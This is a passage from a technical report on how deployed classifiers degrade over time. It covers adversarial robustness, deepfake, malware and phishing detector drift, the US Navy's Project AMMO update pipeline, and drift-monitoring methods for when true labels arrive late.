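| With penalty ($\lambda = 1$) | 89.4 | 69.8 | 48.2 | 31.3 |

The penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about two points and doubled the training time to 17 hours, but it made the network much more robust to attacks not used in training. The gain depends heavily on the settings. In a separate comparison at half the penalty strength, accuracy was 17.4% under spatial distortion and 5.9% under the worst of twelve attacks.

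The researchers then introduced the other three attacks one at a time. After the last update, the network correctly classified 34.9% of photographs under the worst of the four attacks, compared with 29.4% for the same procedure without the penalty. Each update took about three hours. Training from scratch on all four attacks at once took 61 hours with the most thorough method, which reached 37.4%. A faster method took 13 hours and reached 30.8%. On the two other image datasets, training from scratch gave better protection than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a new attack can weaken protection against older ones, though the penalty reduced that loss.

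A classifier that fails on two thirds of inputs under attack would not meet any sensible limit for $\delta_{\text{known}}$. The timings are more encouraging, since they suggest training need not take much of the grace period, at least for a small network.

### When attackers gain new capabilities

Attackers can also become more capable within a type of attack that the defender already knows. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested how well adversarial training works against such attackers, using detectors of malicious Android apps. They trained the detectors against a simulated attacker that had 50% of a fixed list of capabilities, then tested the same detectors against attackers that had 50%, 60% and so on up to 100% of the list.

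When the attacker had the same capabilities in testing as in training, it got an average of 8.7% of malicious apps past the detectors. With the full list of capabilities, it got 91.3% past them. Detectors trained against a different simulated attacker let through 49.5% at first and 96.1% at the end. The better training method stayed ahead at every step, but its lead shrank from 41 percentage points to 5, and by the end neither method offered much protection. A developer who compared the methods only at the start would have greatly overestimated the better one's lasting benefit.

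The attackers in this experiment had full access to the detectors, including their confidence scores. Real attackers usually know less, so their success rates against a deployed product would probably be lower. The experiment also measures decline against attacker capability instead of time, so a developer would have to estimate from incident records whether real attackers would need a month or five years to double their capabilities.

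### Detectors of synthetic images, audio and video

A detector of synthetic media can go out of date even if nobody tries to defeat it, because each new generator produces fakes with different flaws. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media and a free detection service had flagged as possibly fake in 2024. They tested nine open-source detectors, three for each medium, on this material and on the data used in the detectors' original publications. They also fine-tuned the detectors on 60% of the new material and tested 22 commercial models. The table gives AUC, for which random guessing gives 0.5. The first two columns of figures are averages over the three detectors for each medium.

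| Medium | Original test data | 2024 material | Best detector after fine-tuning | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their figures for the individual video detectors give an average fall of about 41%. Percentage falls in AUC understate the damage because guessing already scores 0.5. The detectors had lost around nine tenths or more of their advantage over guessing.

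The age of the detectors explains only part of this. People tend to submit material they cannot judge themselves, so the collection contains more hard cases than social media at large. It also contains things that the older datasets lacked. Even after fine-tuning, audio detectors were 18 percentage points less accurate on clips with background music, and image detectors were 9 points less accurate on pictures with text over them. The clearest evidence about newer generators comes from videos apparently made by diffusion models, the type behind OpenAI's Sora. Two of the original detectors were 21.3 points less accurate on these than on other videos. After fine-tuning on material that included diffusion videos, the gap was 5.4 points, so missing training examples accounted for most of it. For videos with alterations outside the face, the gap widened from 17.4 to 35.5 points after fine-tuning.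 Most video detectors are designed on the assumption that any fakery will be in the face, and more recent examples alone do not fix that.

Fine-tuned detectors were also trained and tested on material from the same year, an advantage that no detector in service has. Their scores show how useful current examples are, but do not measure performance on generators released in 2025. The commercial models were the latest versions available in December 2024, so some of their lead over the original open-source detectors may reflect a later training cutoff. The commercial models' audio score also overstates their accuracy, because the team sometimes relied on agreement between commercial detectors to label a clip as fake.

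Later work supports the general finding but shows that the size of the drop depends on how carefully people train the detectors. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) retrained an image detector that had reached 63% accuracy after fine-tuning. The same approach with better training settings reached 81%, compared with 82% for the best commercial image model. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) generated more than 500,000 fake images with recent methods, which avoids the bias towards material that somebody had found puzzling. Fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 0.6, and ordinary JPEG compression could lower performance significantly. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) lists further benchmarks with the same pattern, including a set of images that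 had fooled human viewers, on which leading detectors performed close to chance.

To isolate the effect of a new generator, a tester would need old and new fakes of similar subjects, from the same sources and with the same compression. Using two scores also helps. *VendorBench-100* (2026) ranks detectors by MCC and uses AUC to break ties, because the two scores diverge for some models. If a detector's MCC falls but its AUC does not, it may need only a new threshold.

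### Changed attacks and changed frequencies

A score can also fall because attacks have become rarer, as the pneumonia example showed for precision and F1. A tester has to remove this effect to find out whether attackers have changed their methods. Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) did so in *DRIFT*, a study of domain names that malicious software generates to contact its operators. They trained three published detectors on data from each year since 2017 and tested them on later years up to 2025, with equal numbers of benign and malicious domains in every training set. They reported the rates of missed detections and false alarms separately, and neither rate depends on how common malicious domains are in the test data. Missed detections rose sharply as the gap between training and testing grew. False alarms rose too, because legitimate names also change. About a third of the entries in a list of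 the million most popular domains are new after a year.

Detectors trained on 2023 data declined quickly within one or two years, so Lee and colleagues conclude that yearly retraining gives at best a short-lived improvement. But the number of malware families seen since 2017, which had risen only from 58 to 81 by the end of 2023, jumped to 148 in 2024. Attackers may have been unusually active that year, or the archive's coverage may have changed. In either case, a decline measured across that jump may not be typical.

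BadDomains, a Polish system that flags newly registered .pl domains likely to host phishing (fake websites that trick people into giving away passwords or card details), performed much worse later in its service. *BadDomains* (Seweryn, Białczak and Chytry-Trzeciak, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.79 on domains registered from September 2023 to March 2024 and 0.17 on those registered from late November 2024 to early April 2025. The two periods are eight months apart, so the figures do not show a collapse within weeks. The team retrained the model every day throughout, so it was not an old model.

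Phishing domains fell from 0.85% of registrations to 0.15% between the two periods. If precision and recall were both 0.79 at first, and recall and the false-alarm rate then stayed the same, this change alone would reduce F1 from 0.79 to about 0.53. Other starting combinations of precision and recall also give an F1 of 0.79, but the change would not reduce F1 below about 0.40 for any of them. The lower frequency of phishing can therefore explain much of the fall in F1, but not all of it.

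Recall also fell. An F1 of 0.79 requires a recall of at least 65%, but from April to July 2025 the model found only 12% of phishing domains at its original threshold of 0.5. Part of this drop may still be an indirect effect of phishing becoming less frequent, because a model retrained on fewer phishing examples tends to give lower scores, so fewer domains reach a fixed threshold. When the team lowered the threshold in line with the recent share of phishing, recall doubled to 24% and F1 rose from 0.19 to 0.30.

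Attackers had also changed their behaviour. The .pl share of the national phishing list fell from 14.4% to 3.2%, while the list itself grew slightly faster, so many attackers had evidently moved to domains outside .pl. Those who remained used subdomains more, and these do not appear in registration data. Incomplete labels also make the result look somewhat worse than it was, since 16 of the 94 false alarms in the last period showed signs of phishing. Counting them as correct would raise F1 to about 0.36. The study does not measure how much each cause contributed.

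The mix of attacks matters as well as their total number. If $w_k$ is the share of attacks that belong to type $k$ and $r_k$ is the recall on that type, overall recall is

$$r = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

so it can fall even if the classifier detects every type as well as before. In the following invented example, a detector's recall falls from 0.905 to 0.68.

| | Share in spring | Recall in spring | Share in autumn | Recall in autumn |
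|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types known at training | 90% | 0.95 | 60% | 0.90 |
| Newer types | 10% | 0.50 | 40% | 0.35 |

With the autumn shares and the spring recalls, overall recall would be 0.77. The changed mix therefore accounts for 0.135 of the fall, and worse detection within the two groups accounts for the other 0.09. An operator who saw only the total could not separate the two effects. An average can also hide a failure in a single group. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) describes periodically retrained detectors whose accuracy stayed around 98% for four malware families but dropped to 60% for a fifth in the middle of the year, which gives a plain average of about 90%.

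### A test with the newest attacks held out

A developer can apply these ideas within the date-ordered test described earlier, keeping the same gap after the cutoff and repeating the test over several cutoffs. Kan and colleagues note that variants of a known malware family are easy to recognise, so the test should separate new examples of known families from new families. For synthetic media, the test should make the same split by generator instead of family. This adds three steps to the procedure.

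1. Record the family of every attack example and the date when anyone first observed that family.
2. Check the training cutoff of any ready-made component, because a network that somebody else trained may have seen newer material.
3. In each test period, report the false-alarm rate on benign inputs, recall on families known before the cutoff, and recall on families that first appeared after it. Also give the result for the worst family and each family's share of attacks.

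The number of new families matters more than the number of examples. If the detector recognises four of the six families that appeared after the cutoff, its performance on a seventh is still very uncertain, even with thousands of examples from each of the six. The first-seen dates also need checking, because a family may have circulated before the archive first recorded it.

Even a careful test of this kind probably underestimates the threat, because attackers designed the held-out attacks to beat older detectors. The developer should therefore also have skilled testers attack the release candidate itself, with a fixed budget of time and access, and, as McFadden and colleagues did, train a trial version with some of the attackers' known capabilities withheld. After release, rerunning the original set of attacks alongside an updated one helps, because scores against the original set stay comparable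 across model versions, while scores against the updated set better reflect the present danger. The developer should report each score with the date of its attack set, for example "70% against attacks known on 1 March 2026".

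## Adding up the delay between training data and field use

A test on past data estimates how much performance a classifier loses by a given age. To use that estimate, an operator has to know how old its models get. Their age depends on how long it takes to turn a new recording into an installed update and how often updates arrive.

### Eight stages to time

The table lists the stages in their usual order, along with who normally controls each one and the two dates used to calculate its length.

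| Stage | Who usually controls it | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | The people who run the equipment | Time of the recording | Arrival of the file in the developer's storage |
| Labelling | Analysts, doctors, or customers who report fraud | Arrival of the file | Entry of the label |
| Training | The developer | Entry of the newest label used | Saving of the final weights |
| Validating | The developer or a separate test team | Saving of the weights | Signing of the test report |
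| Approving | A regulator, security office or risk committee | Signing of the test report | Date of the decision |
| Packaging | The developer and the hardware maker | Date of the decision | Completion of the installation file |
| Transmitting | The operator | Release of the file | Its arrival on the device |
| Installing | The operator or a maintenance crew | Arrival on the device | First prediction logged under the new version number |

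Collecting and labelling together make up the labelling delay, and the five stages after training make up the deployment delay.

The dates in the table include waiting time, so it helps to record when work on each stage began. Suppose a test team receives a model on 1 June, starts work on 12 June and signs its report on 15 June. Validation took 14 days, but the model spent 11 of them in a queue, so faster test computers could save at most three. Approval often includes waiting time too. If a committee meets every 30 days and models are finished at random times, a model waits an average of 15 days for the next meeting.

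Labelling delay is easy to underestimate. Suppose half of all frauds come to light after 5 days and the other half after 60. An analyst who looks up last month's frauds will find only those already labelled, and will report an average delay of 5 days when the true average is 32.5. Measuring the delay on inputs old enough for nearly all their labels to have arrived avoids this error. The same problem affects the training cutoff, because the newest labelled examples are those whose labels arrived quickly. A developer can guard against this by also recording the latest date for which almost all inputs had labels when training began.

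Packaging a model may force the team to repeat its tests. Engineers often shrink a model to fit it onto a small device, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits, and this can change some of its decisions. The test team should therefore check the packaged version as well as the original.

Installation dates also vary across a fleet. A drone at sea or a hospital that postpones its maintenance may run the old model for weeks after the others have updated. If the system logs a version number with every prediction, the operator can calculate the exact age of the model that made it. Without such a log, the operator should report the longest installation delays as well as the typical one.

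### From delays to model age

Let $L$ be the total delay and $P$ the retraining interval, both in days. A model enters service at age $L$, and $s$ days later its age is $L+s$. It leaves when $s$ reaches $P$, so its age runs from $L$ to $L+P$. The average over its time in service is

$$\frac{1}{P}\int_0^P (L+s)\,ds = L+\frac{P}{2}$$

The bank's delays of 10 days for labelling and 28 days for deployment add up to an $L$ of 38 days, excluding training time. The table starts with this $L$ and a 90-day interval, then shows the effect of some improvements.

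| Plan | $L$ | $P$ | Age on entering service | Age on leaving | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 38 | 90 | 38 | 128 | 83 |
| Replace the model every 30 days | 38 | 30 | 38 | 68 | 53 |
| Cut deployment delay to 7 days | 17 | 90 | 17 | 107 | 62 |
| Do both | 17 | 30 | 17 | 47 | 32 |

Cutting the total delay by one day lowers the average age by one day, while cutting the interval by one day lowers it by only half a day. More frequent replacement still lowers the age more in this example, because it removes 60 days from the interval, whereas faster deployment removes 21 days from the delay. But it also triples the number of models that somebody has to train, check and install, from about four a year to twelve. Even daily releases would leave the average age at 38 days or more, because they do not change $L$.

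If a team can prepare only one update at a time, the preparation time also limits the interval. Let $\delta_l$ be the labelling delay and $B$ the time for training and deployment together, so that $L=\delta_l+B$. The team cannot release updates less than $B$ days apart, so the lowest average age it can reach is

$$\delta_l + B + \frac{B}{2} = \delta_l + 1.5B$$

With 10 days for labelling and 28 for preparation, the delay is 52 days. Cutting preparation to 7 days reduces it to 20.5. Faster preparation shortens the delay both directly and by allowing more frequent updates. A larger team can overlap its updates, training one while another waits for approval. The shortest possible interval between updates is then the length of the longest stage. However, the team has to start on the next model before it knows how the last one performs in service.

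Irregular releases make models older than the average interval suggests. If $T$ is the time between one replacement and the next, the average age is

$$L+\frac{E[T^2]}{2\,E[T]}$$

where $E$ stands for the average over all intervals. Intervals that alternate between 30 and 150 days average 90, but with an $L$ of 38 they give an average age of 103 days instead of 83, because most days fall within the long intervals. Failed updates have a similar effect. Suppose one in five scheduled updates fails its checks, independently of the others, and the old model stays in service until the next scheduled date. The average age then rises from 83 to 105.5 days.

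These are averages over days, and an operator may care more about the average over decisions. A card-fraud model that enters service in early October and is replaced after 90 days handles the Christmas rush near the end of its service, so its average age is higher when measured per transaction than per day. Most training examples are also older than the cutoff. If a model learns from data spread evenly over a year, its average example is about six months older than its newest one.

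The formula $L+P/2$ also gives the average response time to a sudden change. Suppose a new kind of fraud appears at a random point in the schedule. The next training cutoff comes $P/2$ days later on average, and the model with that cutoff enters service $L$ days later. The average wait is therefore 83 days at the starting point in the table, and the longest is 128. These figures are optimistic, since a model may need more than a handful of examples to learn the new pattern. If the operator notices the change and starts an update immediately, the wait is about $L$ plus the time it took to notice. Navies face the same kind of sudden change when an opponent lays an unfamiliar type of mine.

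### Project AMMO

Project AMMO is a US Navy programme to speed up updates to the classifiers on underwater drones. The drones survey the seabed with sonar, a classifier picks out objects that may be mines, and sailors review the images. According to Bloomberg, this has mostly replaced the slow job of searching the footage by hand to tell explosives from fish traps. The classifiers need frequent retraining because an object looks different against sand, rock or debris. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, said that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii.

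A mine classifier can therefore go out of date in the time it takes to ship its drone to another sea. Its age in days means little if its newest training images come from a different kind of seabed. It is more useful to measure the time from the first recordings in the new area to the day a model trained on them enters service.

Under the old update process, staff working with the Lionfish, a small underwater drone, had to take the software out of the vehicle and mail it to engineers, who sent it back six months later. Doug Beck, then the DIU's director, described this process at a conference in April 2024, as reported in *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles* (Taylor, 2024). The Navy had also tied recognition updates to the hardware's maintenance schedule, according to *Mean time to effect* (2026) by Domino Data Lab, whose platform connects the project's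 tools.

The DIU asked companies for proposals on 31 May 2022, according to Fiddler AI, one of the firms it later chose. It received 30, according to a Domino announcement in Defense and Munitions. The DIU selected Domino, Fiddler AI, Arize AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases to supply the tools for updating models. Bloomberg reports that the contracts had a ceiling of $7.5 million. Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory were among the organizations that developed the mine-recognition models, ExecutiveBiz reports.

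The tools cover most of the eight stages. The Defense Innovation Unit's catalogue page *Arize Ai — AMMO* lists monitoring models in the field, getting data off the vehicle, retraining the model, compiling it for its particular hardware, validating it and redeploying it. Slides by a Navy captain, Chen (2025), add a step that shrinks the model to save storage without losing performance, and a record of each model's ancestry. Approval was a separate difficulty, and Beck (2024) called the rules for authorising software across the armed services "onerous" in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, testimony prepared for Congress.

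The Navy tried the whole process in an exercise in the fall of 2023. Commander Eli Ford, a manager in the Navy's underwater explosives programme, said in a DIU announcement reported by ExecutiveBiz that the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and returned them to the operators. The DIU reported a 97% reduction in update time, which Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* describes as a drop from six months to a few days. Other accounts differ on the new update time and on what it measures.

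| Who gave the figure | Before | After | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck, in Taylor | 6 months | 1–2 weeks, and 6 days in one exercise | Improving the drone's software and returning it |
| Nick Ksiazek, the DIU's project lead, in Bloomberg | 6 months | Under 1 week | Deploying a model |
| The DIU, in ExecutiveBiz | Not given | 97% less time | Updating models on drones in the 2023 exercise |
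| Domino, in Defense and Munitions | 12 months and 6 months | 2 weeks and 2 weeks | Retraining and deployment |
| Domino, in Domino's 2026 article | 12 months and 6 months | 6 days and 6 days | Retraining and deployment |

A 97% reduction from six months, or about 182 days, leaves five or six days, so the 97% and six-day figures probably describe the same event. Beck's six-day result came from an exercise with Australian forces, probably the one in the fall of 2023, since he called it recent in April 2024. Two weeks is a safer planning figure than six days, because Beck gave one to two weeks as the general result and six days as the result of a single exercise. Domino's August 2026 article applies the six-day figure to both retraining and deployment, without explaining why its earlier figure was two weeks for each.

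It is also unclear how Domino's two figures fit together. If deployment starts after retraining ends, the old process took 18 months and the new one takes between 12 days and four weeks. But Domino also calls the 12 months a retraining "cycle", which could mean the interval between updates. In that case, with a total delay of 6 months, a model would have been 12 months old on average. With a delay and an interval of 6 days each, the average would be 9 days. The reduction is very large either way, but the total delay includes labelling, and none of the accounts in the table specifies whether its time does.

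### What shortened the updates

Beck credited artificial intelligence for the improvement when he spoke in April 2024. But another report of his remarks, *DIU Director Doug Beck Attests DOD’s Progress With Commercial Sector Partnerships* (Cooper, 2024), quotes him describing the tools as "pretty standard" in the commercial technology world. The documented changes are mostly organisational. The Navy separated software updates from hardware maintenance and began sending new models to the drones remotely when they surfaced, instead of taking them out of the water. Three contractor teams worked in one secure cloud environment instead of maintaining separate copies of the same infrastructure. Developers also got software that groups similar recordings, which makes new kinds of object easier to find and label.

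Removing the postal journey and the wait for maintenance may well have saved more time than faster training did. This is only a guess, because the public accounts do not break the six months down by stage. It would be the first thing to check before another organisation copied the approach, because an operator that already installs updates remotely would have much less to gain.

The Navy has since widened the project. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported a $16.5 million award in April 2025 and said the project was expanding beyond mines. A year later, while the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, Domino won a larger contract, which news reports valued at up to $100 million. The official notice, in the Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026), commits $16,596,632 for the first 12 months. Four optional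 years would bring the total to an estimated $99,745,337 and extend the work to April 2031. The notice gives the purpose as machine-learning software for systems throughout the department and does not mention mines or update times.

Reporting on the new contract relies on the company for its figures on speed. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian* (2026) quotes Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, on a hypothetical case in which drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic are then sent to Hormuz. By his account, preparing them would take the Navy one week instead of a year. Military Times got no immediate comment from the Navy.

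### Faster updates and better detection

None of these figures shows that the drones now find more mines. Bloomberg also reported that searches of the seabed took half as long, and that missions needed 10 fewer sailors and finished two days sooner. Campbell attributed these savings to the classifiers, which took over work sailors had done by hand, so the Navy could have had most of the savings even with slow updates. The report gives no figures for the share of mines found or the number of false alarms.

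The Navy could measure the benefit of faster updating by running the old and updated models on the same new recordings, with divers or cameras confirming what each object was. The benefit depends on how quickly the old model declines. If a mine classifier's recall falls by 0.05 in a year, for example, cutting the model's average age from 12 months to 9 days gains at most about 0.05. Frequent updates do not guarantee good detection. The team behind the Polish phishing detector discussed earlier retrained it daily, but it still came to miss most phishing domains.

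According to Domino, a Navy strategy signed in July 2026 introduces an official measure of speed called mean time to effect, the average time needed to turn raw data into an operational result. A programme could improve this figure while its classifier missed more mines, so recall and false alarms should be reported with it.

Lockheed Martin (2026) advertises much shorter times for SensorMAX, a newer naval system that classifies underwater sounds to help helicopter crews find submarines. In a demonstration at RIMPAC, a multinational exercise off Hawaii, two helicopters dropped floating microphones into the sea and passed the sound to the classifier. When a new target appears, operators label its sound, retrain the model and send a small update to the crew. Ocean News' *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates SensorMAX AI Sonar System with US Navy at RIMPAC* gives the retraining time as under five minutes.

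Those five minutes cover only one of the eight stages. An operator still has to recognise and label the new sound, and the update has to reach the aircraft. The company describes the cycle as capture, label, retrain and deploy, with no separate step for validation. Having testers check each update before the crew relies on it would lengthen the delay, but without that check a wrongly labelled sound could affect the crew's decisions within minutes.

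### Delays in medicine and other fields

In medicine, waiting for labels can take much longer than every other step. A developer who waited for complete labels, as in the 39-month follow-up of the London mammography study, would have a total delay of at least 39 months. If the developer released a new model every year, the average age would be at least 45 months, even if training and deployment took no time. The developer can train sooner on the cancers that screening found, but the training data will then lack the missed cancers, which a new model most needs to learn.

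Parts of a system other than the weights can also be old, such as the mammography system's seven-year-old cut-off. An operator should record a separate date for each part fitted to data, including thresholds and calibration.

Outsiders often struggle to work out a medical classifier's age. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025, and could link only 34 of the 1,357 to registered trials. If a trial tests a finished model on new patients, the training data must be older than the trial, so the trial's start date gives the model's minimum age. For example, a model whose trial began in January 2022 was at least four years old in January 2026. For the other 1,323 devices, a hospital has to date the training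 data another way, most simply by asking the manufacturer for the training cutoff before buying.

The available figures from different fields cover different stages, as the table shows.

| System | Reported time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transactions | 10 days and 28 days | Labelling and deployment |
| Breast screening | 39 months | Follow-up to find missed cancers |
| Android malware | About a year | Waiting for antivirus verdicts to settle |
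| Polish phishing domains | 1 day | The retraining interval |
| Naval mine recognition | 6 days to 2 weeks | Updating a model on a drone, with or without labelling |
| Submarine detection | Under 5 minutes | Training alone |

The submarine detector in this table is not always more up to date than the bank's classifier. Its newest training example could be minutes or months old, depending on when the crew last recorded and labelled a new target. A buyer comparing two systems should ask both suppliers when the newest training example was recorded, when the model entered service and when its replacement is due.

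## Monitoring a classifier in use when true labels come late or never

A model's age suggests how much its performance may have declined, but the operator still has to check whether it has. The most direct check is to count mistakes, which requires true labels. These can take days or years to arrive, and some never do. A bank that refuses a payment, for example, may never learn whether it was fraudulent. Without labels, the operator must rely on less direct evidence.

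### Five signals, from confirmed errors to inputs

The table lists the available signals, starting with the one that shows harm most directly.

| Signal | What the operator measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed errors | Mistakes found by comparing predictions with true labels as they arrive | Anything more recent than the labelling delay, and mistakes that nobody reports |
| Audited samples | Mistakes in a random selection of recent cases that experts label promptly | Small declines, and failures on rare classes, because the sample is small |
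| Estimated performance | Accuracy or recall calculated from the model's own confidence | Mistakes that the model makes with high confidence |
| Model outputs | The share of cases flagged and the spread of scores | Changes in the correct labels, and errors that cancel out |
| Input distributions | Differences between recent inputs and those of a reference period | Changes in the correct labels |

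Less direct signals usually arrive sooner. In the London mammography study, the researchers raised the cut-off after about two weeks because the flagging rate was high. Waiting for missed cancers to appear would have taken years. A steady flagging rate is less informative. If a fraud detector starts to miss 20 more frauds a week but also raises 20 more false alarms, it still flags as many transactions as before.

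The three signals that need no labels cannot detect pure concept drift, in which $P(Y \mid X)$ changes but the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ does not. A fixed model's output depends only on its input, so the distributions of its scores, confidence and decisions also stay the same. No other test on unlabelled data can detect this drift either. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, points out that fraudsters exploit this limitation by making their transactions resemble those of ordinary customers.

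When true labels are late or missing, complaints, manual reviews and staff overrides can provide some information about the correct label. But they arrive days or weeks after the problem starts, and a change in staffing or policy can affect them as much as a failing classifier can.

### How long a fall in recall takes to confirm

Even complete labels reveal a decline slowly if the class that matters is rare. Suppose a classifier found 95% of positive cases at release and its recall suddenly drops to 90%. The operator wants a test with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting the drop. The usual approximation for the number of positive cases needed is

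$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

where $p_0$ is the old recall and $p_1$ the new one. The constants come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 0.95 and 0.90, $n$ is about 150.

If 1% of cases are positive, the operator needs 15,000 labelled cases to obtain 150 positive ones. At 500 cases a day, that takes 30 days. If each label takes another 10 days to arrive, the test is complete 40 days after the drop. By then the classifier has handled about 200 positive cases and missed 20 of them, instead of the 10 it would have missed without the drop.

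This calculation is optimistic because it treats the original 95% as exact. If that figure came from a test set with no more positive cases than the new sample, each sample would need about 340, and the wait would be 78 days. Larger drops are much quicker to confirm. A fall from 95% to 80% takes fewer than 30 positive cases to confirm, and these arrive in under six days. Changes in the common class also show up quickly. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6% takes about 3,100 negative cases to detect, or a little over six days, although it is much smaller than the five-point fall in recall.

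An audit avoids the labelling delay if experts can label cases immediately, but they can rarely label enough. If 1% of cases are positive, an audit of 50 randomly chosen cases a day would take 300 days to collect 150 positives. The auditors could find positives faster by checking more of the high-scoring cases and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. Flagged cases are enough to measure precision, but measuring recall also requires a fair number of cases the model scored too low to flag, because the positives it missed are among them.

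### Detectors based on errors

The calculation above assumes that the operator knows when to start collecting cases. But nobody knows when a decline will begin, so drift detectors update their statistics as labels arrive. Xu and Klabjan (2020), in *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels*, call the Drift Detection Method (DDM) the most widely used detector of concept drift. DDM assumes that a classifier's error rate should not rise significantly while the data stay the same.

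1. After $i$ labelled cases, calculate the error rate so far, $p_i$, and its standard deviation, $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$.
2. Keep the values $p_{min}$ and $s_{min}$ from the point at which $p_i + s_i$ was lowest.
3. Issue a warning if $p_i + s_i$ rises above $p_{min} + 2s_{min}$.
4. Report drift if it rises above $p_{min} + 3s_{min}$.

DDM detects a change more slowly after a long period of good performance, because new errors have to raise the average of a long history. Suppose the error rate has been 5% for 1,000 cases and then doubles. Ignoring random variation, DDM issues a warning about 160 cases after the change and reports drift after about 400. If the error rate had been 5% for 10,000 cases before doubling, DDM would report drift after about 960.

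When 1% of cases are positive, a fall in recall from 95% to 90% raises the overall error rate by only 0.05 percentage points, which DDM would take a very long time to detect. An operator who cares about missed cases should therefore run DDM on positive cases alone.

Adaptive Windowing (ADWIN) keeps a long history of old results from hiding a recent change. It stores a window of recent results, each marked right or wrong, splits the window at many different points, and compares the error rates before and after each split. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, ADWIN reports drift and drops the older results. Suppose the window holds 1,500 results with 5% errors followed by 500 with 10%. The average over the whole window is 6.25%, only slightly above 5%, but splitting after the first 1,500 shows that the error rate has doubled. The window grows while the error rate is stable,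 so ADWIN can gradually detect smaller changes.

Both methods were designed for labels that arrive immediately. With a 10-day labelling delay they still work, but they detect every change at least 10 days late. Xu and Klabjan's own system adds signals that can show problems earlier. It applies a rule like DDM's to six signals and combines the results by a form of majority vote. Two of the signals need labels. One is a weighted average of past errors, and the other measures how strongly newly labelled data would change the model's parameters. The other four track the model's uncertainty and the inputs. In their experiments the combination beat every other detector they tried. But the vote can overrule a correct detection, since pure concept drift would affect only the two signals that use labels. Solozobov cites a benchmark of more than 2,700 configurations in which no single detector was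 best for all types and speeds of drift.

### Sequential tests that limit false alarms

Checking for a decline every day also raises the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on fresh data each day, will produce a false alarm about once every 20 days. Adding each day's data to one growing sample does not solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a standard test with a 10% false-alarm rate on up to 1,000 observations. The rate stayed within 10% when they tested the data once. When they tested repeatedly as the data came in, the chance of at least one false alarm soon passed 10%.

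A simple correction is to divide the permitted 10% false-alarm rate among all the planned checks, but each check then needs much stronger evidence, so real declines take longer to detect. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use confidence bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check after every label and stop at any moment without raising the false-alarm rate.

1. Choose what to monitor, such as the error rate, the increase to tolerate, $\varepsilon_{tol}$, and the permitted chance of a false alarm, $\delta$. The loss on a single case must have a fixed upper limit.
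2. Before release, calculate from labelled test data an upper bound $\hat U_S$ on the error rate under the original conditions.
3. In service, update a lower bound $\hat L_T^{(t)}$ on the error rate after each new label or batch of labels.
4. Raise an alarm if

$$\hat L_T^{(t)} > \hat U_S + \varepsilon_{tol}$$

If the true error rate never exceeds the original one by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most $\delta$, however long monitoring continues. For example, if the upper bound on the original error rate is 8% and the operator tolerates an increase of 5 points, the alarm sounds only once there is high confidence that the error rate in service is above 13%.

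The procedure measures performance, so it does not raise an alarm for harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, distorted new images in several ways and set the tolerance at 10 percentage points. Only one distortion consistently raised an alarm. It moved the digits within the image, and to a human reader it was arguably the mildest. A test for any change in the images could have raised an alarm for all the distortions.

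The guarantee covers false alarms but not the speed of detection. If conditions keep changing, the quantity under test is the running risk, which is the average error rate since monitoring began. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 300 days and then jumps to 15%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the running risk does not pass 10% for another 300 days. Starting a new test every day, and raising an alarm when any of them does, avoids this delay, but false alarms will then eventually happen. If each test has a $\delta$ of 0.001, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 days.

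Researchers have since tried to reduce the need for labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) still controls the false-alarm rate but uses only inputs, so it has to infer which cases are likely to be errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tracks the running risk. Prediction-powered methods combine many predicted labels with a few true ones, which correct the predictions. This approach is more promising for an operator with a small audit budget, because protecting against concept drift requires some true labels.

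### When late labels describe a situation already past

During a gradual change, late labels describe an earlier stage of it. How misleading they are depends on how the labelling delay $\Delta$ compares with the duration of the change $W$. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, define the delay-to-drift ratio as

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta}{W}$$

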